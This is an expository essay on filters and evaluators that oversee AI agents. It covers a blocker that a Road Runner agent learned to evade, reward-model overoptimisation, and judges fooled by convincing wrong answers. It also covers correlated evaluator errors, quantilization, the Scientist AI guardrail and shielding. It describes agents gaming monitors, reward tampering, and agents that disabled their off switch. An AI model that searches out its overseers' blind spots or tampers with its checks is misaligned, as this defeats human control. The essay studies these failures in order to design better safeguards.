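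In the discussion below the article, a commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul doubts that anyone will build a system that maximises some quantity while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because the design "looks totally doomed". He sees the problem as a reason to avoid explicitly specified goals. An ethics filter that adds a list of exclusions to a fixed reward is the kind of design he expects sensible developers to avoid.

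### A trained blocker in three Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment that tested both an easy and a hard case. A person watched a new agent play Atari games for the first 4.5 hours of its training. Whenever the agent was about to do something the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. The Blocker took over from the person while the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

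The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the games. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker in place, the agents caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well.

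*Road Runner* was harder because the agent can increase its score by dying at the right moment. It then repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than on the unfamiliar second level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare early in training, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the rate of an agent without oversight. The agent had learned to move along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to detect the danger because this position looks unlike the rest of the game.

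The agent got past the Blocker without having a model of it. It tried many actions at random, and those that led to an undetected death earned more reward. The penalty for blocked attempts couldn't prevent this, because it didn't apply to attempts the Blocker missed.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, a fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight. At the new rate, 16 million frames would still include about 1,600 deaths.

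The *Pong* Blocker, by contrast, stopped every catastrophe that several other agents would have caused, including a "catastrophe loving" agent that had learned to enter the forbidden zone for reward. A catastrophe in *Pong* always takes the same simple form, a paddle that is too low, and is always visible and recognisable in the image. About 120 labelled examples were enough for the Blocker to learn it.

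The test was also easier than the paper's phrase "robust to adversarial agents" suggests. The catastrophe-loving agent had earlier learned to enter the zone on a modified version of the game without the Blocker. It therefore tried to enter often, but its training had not rewarded it for finding the Blocker's mistakes. In ordinary *Pong*, the agent has nothing to gain from entering the zone. The result shows that a filter can reliably recognise a simple harm that an agent attempts often, but it is weaker evidence that a filter can withstand an agent searching for its errors.

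Good scores on held-out examples can also mislead when the agent gains no reward from harm. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, trained similar blockers for small grid worlds, including one where the agent had to cross an island without stepping into the water. A blocker trained on 1,000 supervised steps of an ordinary learning agent recognised 96% of the dangerous actions in a held-out test. Yet the same type of agent entered the water 157 times while training with a blocker and 188 times without one. The researchers got a better blocker by collecting examples from an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. It recognised all the dangerous actions in the test, but an agent that used this planning method and then trained behind the blocker still entered the water 22 times.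 They don't explain the gap. One likely cause is that agents reach situations that the test examples don't represent.

### Selection against learned judges

Researchers have recently studied search against evaluators in more detail in language models. The simplest search is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the system returns the one a judge scores highest. The judge is often a reward model, a network trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. This search maximises the judge's score, so it is more exposed to the judge's errors than a gated agent is.

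In 2022, Gao and colleagues described reward-model overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising as the search gets stronger, while the true quality of the answers can fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that in best-of-N sampling, performance commonly rises with N at first and then declines.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whether or Where?* why a judge's average accuracy can fail to predict the decline. With 64 answers, the highest-scoring one falls in the top 1% of the judge's score distribution about half the time. A fault confined to that 1% hardly changes the judge's average accuracy but can determine which answer users see.

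Whether the decline happens at all depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. Suppose again that the score is true quality plus an error, and that quality has an upper and a lower limit:

| Distribution of the judge's errors | Effect of considering more answers |
|---|---|
| Normal (Gaussian), with the same spread for all answers | Quality keeps improving towards the best possible |
| Laplace, where large errors are more common | Quality improves, then levels off |
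| Heavy-tailed, where huge errors are not very rare | Quality eventually returns to that of a random answer |
| Normal, but with the largest spread for bad answers | Quality can fall below that of a random answer |

An extremely high score can come from a very good answer, a very large scoring error or both. If errors are normally distributed, huge ones are so rare that true quality is still needed to explain an extreme score. If errors are heavy-tailed, one huge error can explain the score by itself, and the score no longer provides any information about quality.

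The problem was less common on real data than the theory might suggest. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, using pools of 32 answers per question. Failures at the top of the score range were rare and occurred only in coding tasks. A separate test used up to 256 answers to each mathematics problem. When one reward model was given only the answers, its share of correct selections peaked with four answers to choose from and was about six percentage points lower with 256. There was no clear decline when the model was also given the question.

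The same paper derives a formula that matches the arithmetic of the harmful plans. If two judges differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, the results of selecting with them can differ by at most

$$\big(R_{\max}-R_{\min}\big)\,\big(1-(1-\delta)^N\big)$$

where R is the true quality. A fault that affects the top 0.01% is therefore almost invisible with 100 answers and can dominate with 10,000. Testers who want to find such faults in a filter have to search about as hard as the deployed agent will.

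Training against a judge can produce a larger gap between the share of answers it accepts and the share that are correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had small language models answer school mathematics problems and judge their own answers without seeing a reference solution, then trained them to produce the answers they had accepted. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% as wrong answers became more convincing, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the correct solutions as the training signal instead, the acceptance rate did not inflate this way.

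Those figures come from a setting that deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without writing out its reasoning. With reasoning allowed, one model was right about 84% of the time before this training, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about nine percentage points afterwards. Zhou points out that the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that rarely makes mistakes has few chances to pass one off as correct. The equivalent for an ethics filter is an agent that rarely finds a harmful plan worth proposing, so the limit offers little reassurance when harmful plans earn high reward.

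We should not expect one curve to describe all these systems. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that studies of training, selection and prompting give evidence of shared mechanisms of failure but not of a universal law, because they use different tasks and measures. In one of its examples, a set of 47 contract-analysis cases, exploiting the judge raised the pass rate from 68.1% to 100%.

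### Retraining the filter on its failures

The *Road Runner* result is the best argument for repairing a filter after it fails, since 20 minutes of work cut the death rate by a factor of 20. But the repair only corrected old labels, so it doesn't show how well a filter improves when developers add examples of each new exploit. Developers also can't repair failures they don't notice, and in a real task the failure that reveals the error may have hurt someone.

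New failures also become harder to collect as the agent improves. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a blocker as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where t_human is the time a person needs per observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophes the classifier has to see, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In *Pong* these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would have taken 110 days of continuous watching.

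An agent that seeks out catastrophes in a simulation would provide examples much faster. Developers could run the strongest search they can against the filter there and train the filter on whatever gets through. This works as long as their search is at least as strong as the agent's and the simulation includes the situations that matter. If the agent later becomes more capable, they have to repeat the process, which is the cycle in the heroin example.

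### A stricter threshold

Blocking more actions is simpler. Saunders and colleagues began with a threshold that blocked many harmless actions and gradually relaxed it until the agent could learn the game. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts a filter's misses from 1% to 0.1% but raises its false alarms from 5% to 30%. With 10,000 plans, the risk in the earlier example falls from 63% to 9.5%, and the agent still has nearly 7,000 acceptable plans to choose from. False alarms therefore do less damage when the agent searches widely, unless they mainly block the best acceptable plans.

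A stricter threshold catches only the harmful plans that the evaluator rated as uncertain. If the evaluator rates a bird in the top corner as safe with high confidence, no usable threshold will block the move. Strong search tends to find these high-confidence errors because they remain after the threshold removes the uncertain ones.

Some direct evidence supports erring on the strict side. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares overly generous automatic checkers with overly severe ones. Models learned to exploit the generous checkers during training, whereas the severe ones only reduced the benefits of training. The researchers recommend measuring a checker's selection errors on a grid of test cases before using it in training, because in their tests these errors predicted the outcome and overall accuracy did not. They trained no model above 4 billion parameters, and their tasks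 involved access rules with exact answers, so the results may differ for moral judgements.

The extreme version is a whitelist, which allows only types of action that someone has approved. Arbital recommends this over a growing list of prohibitions. A whitelist blocks unfamiliar types of exploit by default, though an approved type may still include harmful cases. It also blocks good ideas that nobody anticipated, which removes much of the reason for using a strong search.

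### Limiting the search

Developers can also limit how many plans the agent considers. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a maximum N for the tasks where the judge's top scores looked unreliable, then confirmed on the other half that the limit helped. In the harmful-plans example, considering 100 plans instead of 10,000 cuts the risk per decision from 63% to 1%. But an agent that makes 100 such decisions considers 10,000 plans in total, so its chance of doing harm at least once is again 63%.

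A more careful way to limit search is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies advanced AI. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the designer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take, weighted by likelihood. The agent ranks these actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

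The guarantee follows from one observation. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution D. If c(a) is the harm from action a, and harm is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a. Picking from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times. Taylor also proves that no other strategy does better under this kind of limit on cost.

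This limit may still be too loose. If 1% of plans are harmful and they earn the highest rewards, the top 1% are all harmful, so an unfiltered quantilizer with q = 0.01 always chooses a harmful plan. If a filter misses 1% of the harmful plans and has no false alarms, about one in 10,000 of the plans that pass is harmful. Choosing from the top 1% of those plans then carries a risk of about 1% per decision, however many plans there are. With the same filter and 10,000 plans, the maximiser's risk was 63%.

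The combination also makes ordinary tests of a filter more informative. Testers can measure how much harm gets past the filter when plans come from the trusted distribution, then multiply by 1/q to get an upper limit on the harm that gets past it when the agent chooses the plans. For best-of-N, the multiplier is N, because considering N plans makes any plan at most N times as likely to be chosen as under the trusted distribution. No such multiplier exists for an agent that searches without limit.

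The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the trusted distribution being trustworthy. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that it also fails if large benefits that the reward does not measure can offset harm in the average. Suppose half of the trusted actions do 100 units of unmeasured harm and the other half do 100 units of unmeasured good. The average is zero, but if the harmful half earns more reward, the quantilizer will pick only from that half. Designers can avoid this by counting harm separately instead of subtracting good from it.

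Repeated choices are another weakness. If the agent picks from the top 10% at each of five steps, a harmful sequence of actions can become 10⁵ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Choosing once among complete policies limits the factor to 10, but requires examples of whole episodes.

Carey tested that approach in three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In a pinball game, an ordinary reward-maximising agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on human play achieved better true results than the reward-maximising agents in all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation of the human players in one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a limited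 set of recorded games, so they only approximated the distribution that the guarantee describes.

Quantilization leaves the reward function unchanged, but designers can't add it from outside the agent, as they can with a gate, because it changes how the agent chooses actions. It also needs data on trusted behaviour. A frozen agent that already puts nearly all its probability on the highest-reward actions can't provide that data, because the strong search took place during its training.

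## What makes an evaluator independent, and what does independence buy?

Another defence against a filter's errors is to have a separate system make the judgement, or to add a second evaluator that can catch what the existing one misses. How much this helps depends on what "separate" means, because an evaluator from a different supplier can still overlook the same harms.

### Five requirements

An evaluator can be independent in some respects and not in others, so it helps to check each requirement by itself.

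| Requirement | Failure it prevents | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator gains nothing from the agent's reward | Approving harmful actions because they pay | The evaluator's objective |
| Nobody trains or selects it on the agent's success | Gradual drift towards leniency | Its training signal and how developers choose between versions |
| It differs from the agent and from other evaluators in data and design | Shared blind spots | How often they make errors on the same test cases |
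| It has its own information about the world | Approving an action because the agent's account leaves out the harm | The sensors and records it reads |
| The agent cannot alter it | Tampering | Access permissions and change logs |

An evaluator that doesn't have deliveries as its goal can still become lenient. Suppose a company tries ten versions of the parcel robot's evaluator and keeps the one that allows the most deliveries. Versions that miss pushes allow more deliveries, so the company will tend to pick one of them. Independence therefore also requires that the evaluator not be trained or selected for allowing deliveries. Keeping verdicts out of the agent's training is a separate requirement, which stops the agent from learning to evade them.

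An evaluator benefits from separate information even when nobody is trying to deceive it. In the OSGuard tests, a guardrail that read the browser's history directly would not have depended on the same screen as the agent. Similarly, a camera on the bridge would let an evaluator notice a pedestrian missing from the robot's report.

The agents that learned to disable their off switch show that tampering is a real risk. Auditors can look for openings in advance by listing everything the agent can write to or switch off.

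Differences in data and design are the hardest to verify, because systems with different origins can still make the same mistakes. The direct check is to test both systems on the same harmful actions and count how often they miss the same ones.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two evaluators each miss 5% of harmful actions, and the filter blocks an action if either one objects. A harmful action then gets through only if both miss it. For a miss rate p, the probability of this is

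$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the evaluators always miss the same actions. At ρ = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%.

The last column below applies these rates to the earlier search example, in which the agent considers 10,000 plans, 1% of them are harmful, and the harmful ones have the highest rewards. As before, this assumes that misses on different plans are independent.

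| Correlation between the evaluators | Harmful actions both miss | Risk of harm with 10,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 0.49% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 93% |
| 1 (same as one evaluator) | 5% | 99% |

A correlation of only 0.05 between two evaluators' misses nearly doubles the rate at which both miss. A small correlation matters more when miss rates are lower, because the joint miss rate under independence, p², shrinks faster than each evaluator's own miss rate, p.

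Adding more evaluators may not help much. A correlation of 0.5 could arise because the evaluators always agree on half of the harmful actions and judge the other half independently. In that case, the share that all n evaluators miss is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × (5%)ⁿ, which is about 2.6% with two evaluators and never falls below 2.5%.

A less accurate evaluator can therefore be the better addition. Suppose the first evaluator misses 5% of harmful actions. If the second misses 10%, but its misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first one's, about 1.2% of harmful actions get past both. That is less than half the rate for two evaluators that each miss 5% and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5.

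Independent evaluators can also wrongly block more acceptable actions than correlated ones. If each of two evaluators wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable actions, and either can block an action alone, the pair wrongly blocks 9.75% when these errors are independent and about 7.4% when their correlation is 0.5. Ideally, the two would miss different harmful actions but wrongly block the same acceptable ones.

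### Programs written by different people

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that programs written separately will fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

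Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, several programmers checking whether three points lie on a straight line remembered the case where the angle between the points is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made some of them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove individual slips more easily than common misunderstandings.

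A second program still improved reliability. The test counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. If the programs had failed independently, that second figure would have been about 0.4. A correlation of roughly 0.02 between failures is enough to produce this gap, so multiplying the failure rates would have greatly overestimated the pair's reliability.

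Knight and Leveson used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and did not claim that their result holds for all software. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption when the required reliability is extremely high, because joint failures are then too rare to count. Even if two independent evaluators each miss 5% of harmful cases, a tester would need about 4,000 such cases to observe ten joint misses.

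### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so we might expect them to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

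Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. A developer who replaces a weak evaluator with a stronger one may therefore get an evaluator that misses less but shares more of its misses with other strong models.

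Agreement on a wrong answer is not quite what matters for a filter. An evaluator that only allows or blocks has just one way to be wrong about each action, so the important question is whether two evaluators are wrong about the *same* actions. Goel and colleagues build their measure on one that answers this directly:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases by chance. If they match on 91%, k is 0.5. When both models have the same error rate, k equals the correlation ρ, so an auditor can measure k on harmful test cases and use it as ρ in the formula for joint misses.

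Voting doesn't remove shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The last figure is encouraging for a filter that lets any evaluator block an action, because only one evaluator needs to recognise the harm, but such a filter would also block a harmless action whenever any of the 15 raised a false alarm.

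Forecasting is closer to an evaluator's task of predicting consequences. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found typical among people. If two evaluators each missed 5% of harmful actions and their misses were that closely correlated, both would miss the same harmful action about 3.9% of the time. The correlation may be different for judgments about harm, but the result is a strong reason not to treat models from three companies as three independent opinions.

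### Judges that favour similar models

A model that judges another model's work may also favour work that resembles its own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether answers from 39 models were correct, without showing the judges the solutions. Models whose mistakes were more similar to the judge's received higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models resemble each other, but the effect remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a more accurate Llama model at 67%.

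If a judge prefers answers from its own model family, those answers may simply be better. To separate quality from favouritism, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) kept the candidate fixed and changed the judge. The study used four families of open models and collected 9,312 judgements of paired answers, in which no judge assessed its own output. Candidates from the Qwen family, for example, won 62.0% of the support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Across the four families, the advantage of having a judge from the same family ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and it persisted when the researchers took human ratings of quality into account.

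Familiarity seems to be part of the reason for the family effect. The judges found text from their own family more predictable, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%. This also suggests why hiding the author's name may not be enough. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges of medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

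Not every test finds the effect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) checked three model families and found no significant preference for any of them. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for leading models to pass unsafe responses from their own families. The CAREBench result is the most relevant to ethics filters, since most of the other studies tested which answer was better or whether it was correct, not whether it was harmful. The case against using an evaluator from the agent's own family is therefore plausible but indirect. Choosing one from another family is easy, but it does not replace measuring the overlap in misses.

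Shared errors also matter more for some harms than others. A careless agent does harm because it overlooks something, and a similar evaluator may overlook it too. A reward-maximising agent may do harm because causing harm increases its reward, whether or not the agent represents it as harm. A different evaluator helps against that agent only if it closes the gaps the agent's search would find.

### The Scientist AI guardrail

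An evaluator with its own goals could be as dangerous as the agent it checks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an evaluator without goals, called a Scientist AI. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain the data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms from an agent's proposed action, and the system would block the action if the risk exceeded a limit set by people. On the bridge, it might estimate how likely someone is to end up in the water if the robot moves south. It would not propose routes or try to keep anyone out of the water.

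Bengio and colleagues argue that "understanding is intrinsically safer than acting". One of their worries about agents is reward tampering, in which an agent takes control of whatever produces its reward and then protects that arrangement from people who might end it. A system whose training objective does not depend on events in the world has no such reward to protect. They also propose asking their system, the Scientist AI, to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it cannot make a forecast come true by publishing it.

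The proposal was a research plan without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) made part of it precise. The paper's "Predictor" estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a broad set of possible theories on a fixed dataset.

The dataset has to distinguish facts from claims. If someone writes on a website that the bridge is always empty at dusk, the dataset records that they wrote it. It treats whether the bridge really is empty as an unknown, which the Predictor must estimate from all the evidence. This is meant to make the Predictor answer questions about the world rather than imitate what people would write.

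A sentence such as "torture is wrong" enters the Predictor's data as something a person said, which limits what it can contribute to ethics. Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the Predictor would converge on moral truth. People still have to decide which events count as harmful, and the Predictor then estimates how likely an action is to cause them.

### Consequence-invariance

The central requirement, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance, is that training never rewards, penalises or selects a Predictor because of what happens when someone uses its answers. This applies to good effects as well as bad ones. Developers may train the Predictor on records of past bridge crossings and score its estimates for accuracy, but they may not favour a version because fewer people fell into the river after it went into service. They may include such events as ordinary records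 in the dataset for a later training run, but may not use them to score the version that helped cause them.

ReGuard, the recovery filter for cars and shopping carts, would not meet this requirement. Its training rewards actions that keep the system safe, so it learns to steer events, though towards an outcome people want.

The formal definition uses a thought experiment about relabelling the future. Let σ be a way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and exchanges only futures that were equally likely before any data came in. A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

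$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

for every such swap and every question about y given x. The training process has a matching condition: if we relabel the futures in this way, each possible training update must remain as likely as before. Training then has no reason to favour a Predictor for bringing about one of two equivalent futures.

In one of the paper's examples, a counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. The published forecast influences the direction, so a dishonest Predictor could steer the counter. Suppose a Predictor tries to bring it to +5 by pushing right whenever it is below 5 and left whenever it is above. If we swap left and right, the same behaviour steers to −5, so this Predictor treats two equivalent futures differently and fails the test. But a Predictor that steers the counter back to zero passes, because swapping left and right leaves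 zero unchanged.

The condition therefore rules out only some kinds of steering. Bengio and colleagues also say it is difficult to certify by observing a system's behaviour. An auditor would have to inspect the training process itself. Bengio and colleagues leave open exactly how the condition relates to the simpler ban on rewarding consequences.

### What the theorem bounds

A consequence-invariant training process could still produce a harmful Predictor by accident. The main theorem concerns the probability of this.

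The designer first chooses a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail predicts how much releasing it, rather than withholding it, would increase the log-odds of H. It withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold α. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). An answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70 to the log-odds, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. The same threshold would block an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to two in a million, because the rule depends on the relative increase in risk.

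A Predictor is "dangerous" if using it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of H over the whole deployment by more than a second limit, compared with never answering. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

To define these two quantities, we group Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the target. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when their parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. If at most one in a billion Predictors in each group were dangerous and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

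The proof is short. Within each group, the share of dangerous Predictors is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every group, and so is the average over the groups. The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that C_bad and R_shell are both small.

For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical messages each, so the guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 messages in the harmful direction. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

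This number is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But Knight and Leveson's programs show why the intuition needs care, since one misunderstanding can cause thousands of errors at once. If a Predictor failed to recognise a particular style of manipulation, it could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. The paper allows for this possibility, since its argument for rarity weakens if harmful errors line up with changes that the training loss hardly penalises.

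The argument about C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards dangerous Predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by accident. This is reasonable, but researchers cannot calculate either number directly in practice. They could disprove a claimed value by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar loss, but failing to find them would not show that the value is small.

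The theorem leaves several risks outside its scope:

- **Honest mistakes.** Even a perfect match to the Bayesian posterior may fail to recognise a hazard if the data contain too little about it.
- **Misuse.** People can use accurate predictions to do harm.
- **Accumulated risk.** Many answers that each pass the guardrail could together exceed the overall limit, so designers have to check or assume that they don't.
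- **Agents.** The result doesn't cover an agent built around the Predictor, questions designed to fool it, or several Predictors that interact.

The paper sets requirements for separating facts from claims, but it gives no finished algorithm and reports no experiments. It also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. A filter on an agent would instead need a safe fallback action, but the examples of the speeding car and the child in the river show that one is not always available.

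The argument for rarity is that a Predictor's errors are unlikely to form a harmful pattern by chance. Its omission of agents matters most here, because a reward-maximising agent can search for plans that the Predictor happens to misjudge, even if the Predictor's errors are scattered and unintended. A disinterested evaluator has no reason to approve harm and no training pressure to be lenient, but disinterest doesn't give it better information or stop it from sharing errors with other models trained on the same text.

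### Does a second system only move the problem?

A sceptic can object that an evaluator of this kind only moves the alignment problem. Designers add a filter because they can't write a reward function that captures everything they care about, but the evaluator also needs a standard of harm. If the designers had a standard that could withstand a strong search for loopholes, they could put it in the reward. Otherwise, the agent can exploit gaps in the evaluator's standard.

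Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that specifying harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably already solve alignment. They argue that their definition of harm, H, need not be perfect, because the Predictor is not trained to prevent harm and H affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. This argument works for the Predictor, which has no incentive to search for gaps in H, but it works less well when a reward-maximising agent proposes the actions, because that agent does have this incentive.

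A better reply is that judging can be easier than acting. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some effort, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 works. The parcel robot has to find a good route, while its evaluator only has to check whether the next step would push someone. The evaluator can also specialise in a few serious harms and block doubtful cases, whereas the agent has to complete the task. If judging is easier in these ways, designers have replaced the original problem with a smaller one rather than merely moved it.

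The multiplication is easy to check because the answer contains everything the checker needs. Many plans don't contain enough information to show that they are safe. One successful delivery shows that a route works, but showing that a plan is harmless means ruling out every serious way it could hurt someone, including ways nobody has thought of. The evaluator may then have to predict the consequences itself, so its judgment depends on how well it can predict them.

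Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its own answers as the key for marking other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. A filter with the same flaws would approve a harmful plan when neither it nor the agent predicts the danger, and would block a good plan that only the agent can work out.

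The reply therefore fails when the evaluator has to understand a plan better than the planner does. For example, an agent might propose a long computer program to run a city's water supply, with a flaw that would appear only during a rare combination of storms. An evaluator that can't simulate that combination has no easier way to find the flaw. The reply is also weaker when the agent writes the only description of the plan, or when training has already selected plans that look safe to this evaluator.

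Designers can make plans easier to judge by requiring the agent to keep them short, explain each step and prefer actions that people can undo. They can also have the filter block every plan the evaluator cannot understand, but like a whitelist, this blocks good plans too.

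## Can a filter come with a guarantee?

Testing shows only how a filter handles the actions tested, and an agent that searches hard for reward can find others. A mathematical guarantee would cover every action the agent could propose. One way to get such a guarantee is to assume a correct model of the task, as in shielding. Another is to weigh many possible models and block an action if any plausible one predicts too much harm.

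### A shield for a small grid

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the designer writes the forbidden condition in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. **G** means "at every step" and **X** means "at the next step". A ban on collisions is then

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{collision}$$

Rules can also involve duration. In one of the paper's test grids, a robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, which we can write as

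$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{bomb} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{bomb} \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{bomb})$$

A program turns each rule into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks how close events have come to a violation. For the bomb rule, the automaton only has to count the steps on the bomb, and that count gives the shield the small amount of memory it needs.

The designer also supplies a model of what can happen after each action. Suppose the parcel robot starts at the top of a grid with four rows and two columns. In the left column, rows 2 and 3 are a steep ramp where the robot can't brake or turn, so it rolls down one row per step. Somebody may be standing at the foot of the ramp in row 4. The right column is an ordinary path where the robot can stop or turn.

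The algorithm treats this as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows, and it works backwards from the violation:

1. Rolling into the foot of the ramp could cause a collision, so that cell is lost.
2. In row 3 of the ramp, every action leads to the foot, so row 3 is lost too.
3. In row 2 of the ramp, every action leads to row 3, so row 2 is lost.
4. In each of the other five cells, the robot has at least one action that keeps it among those five, so the search stops.

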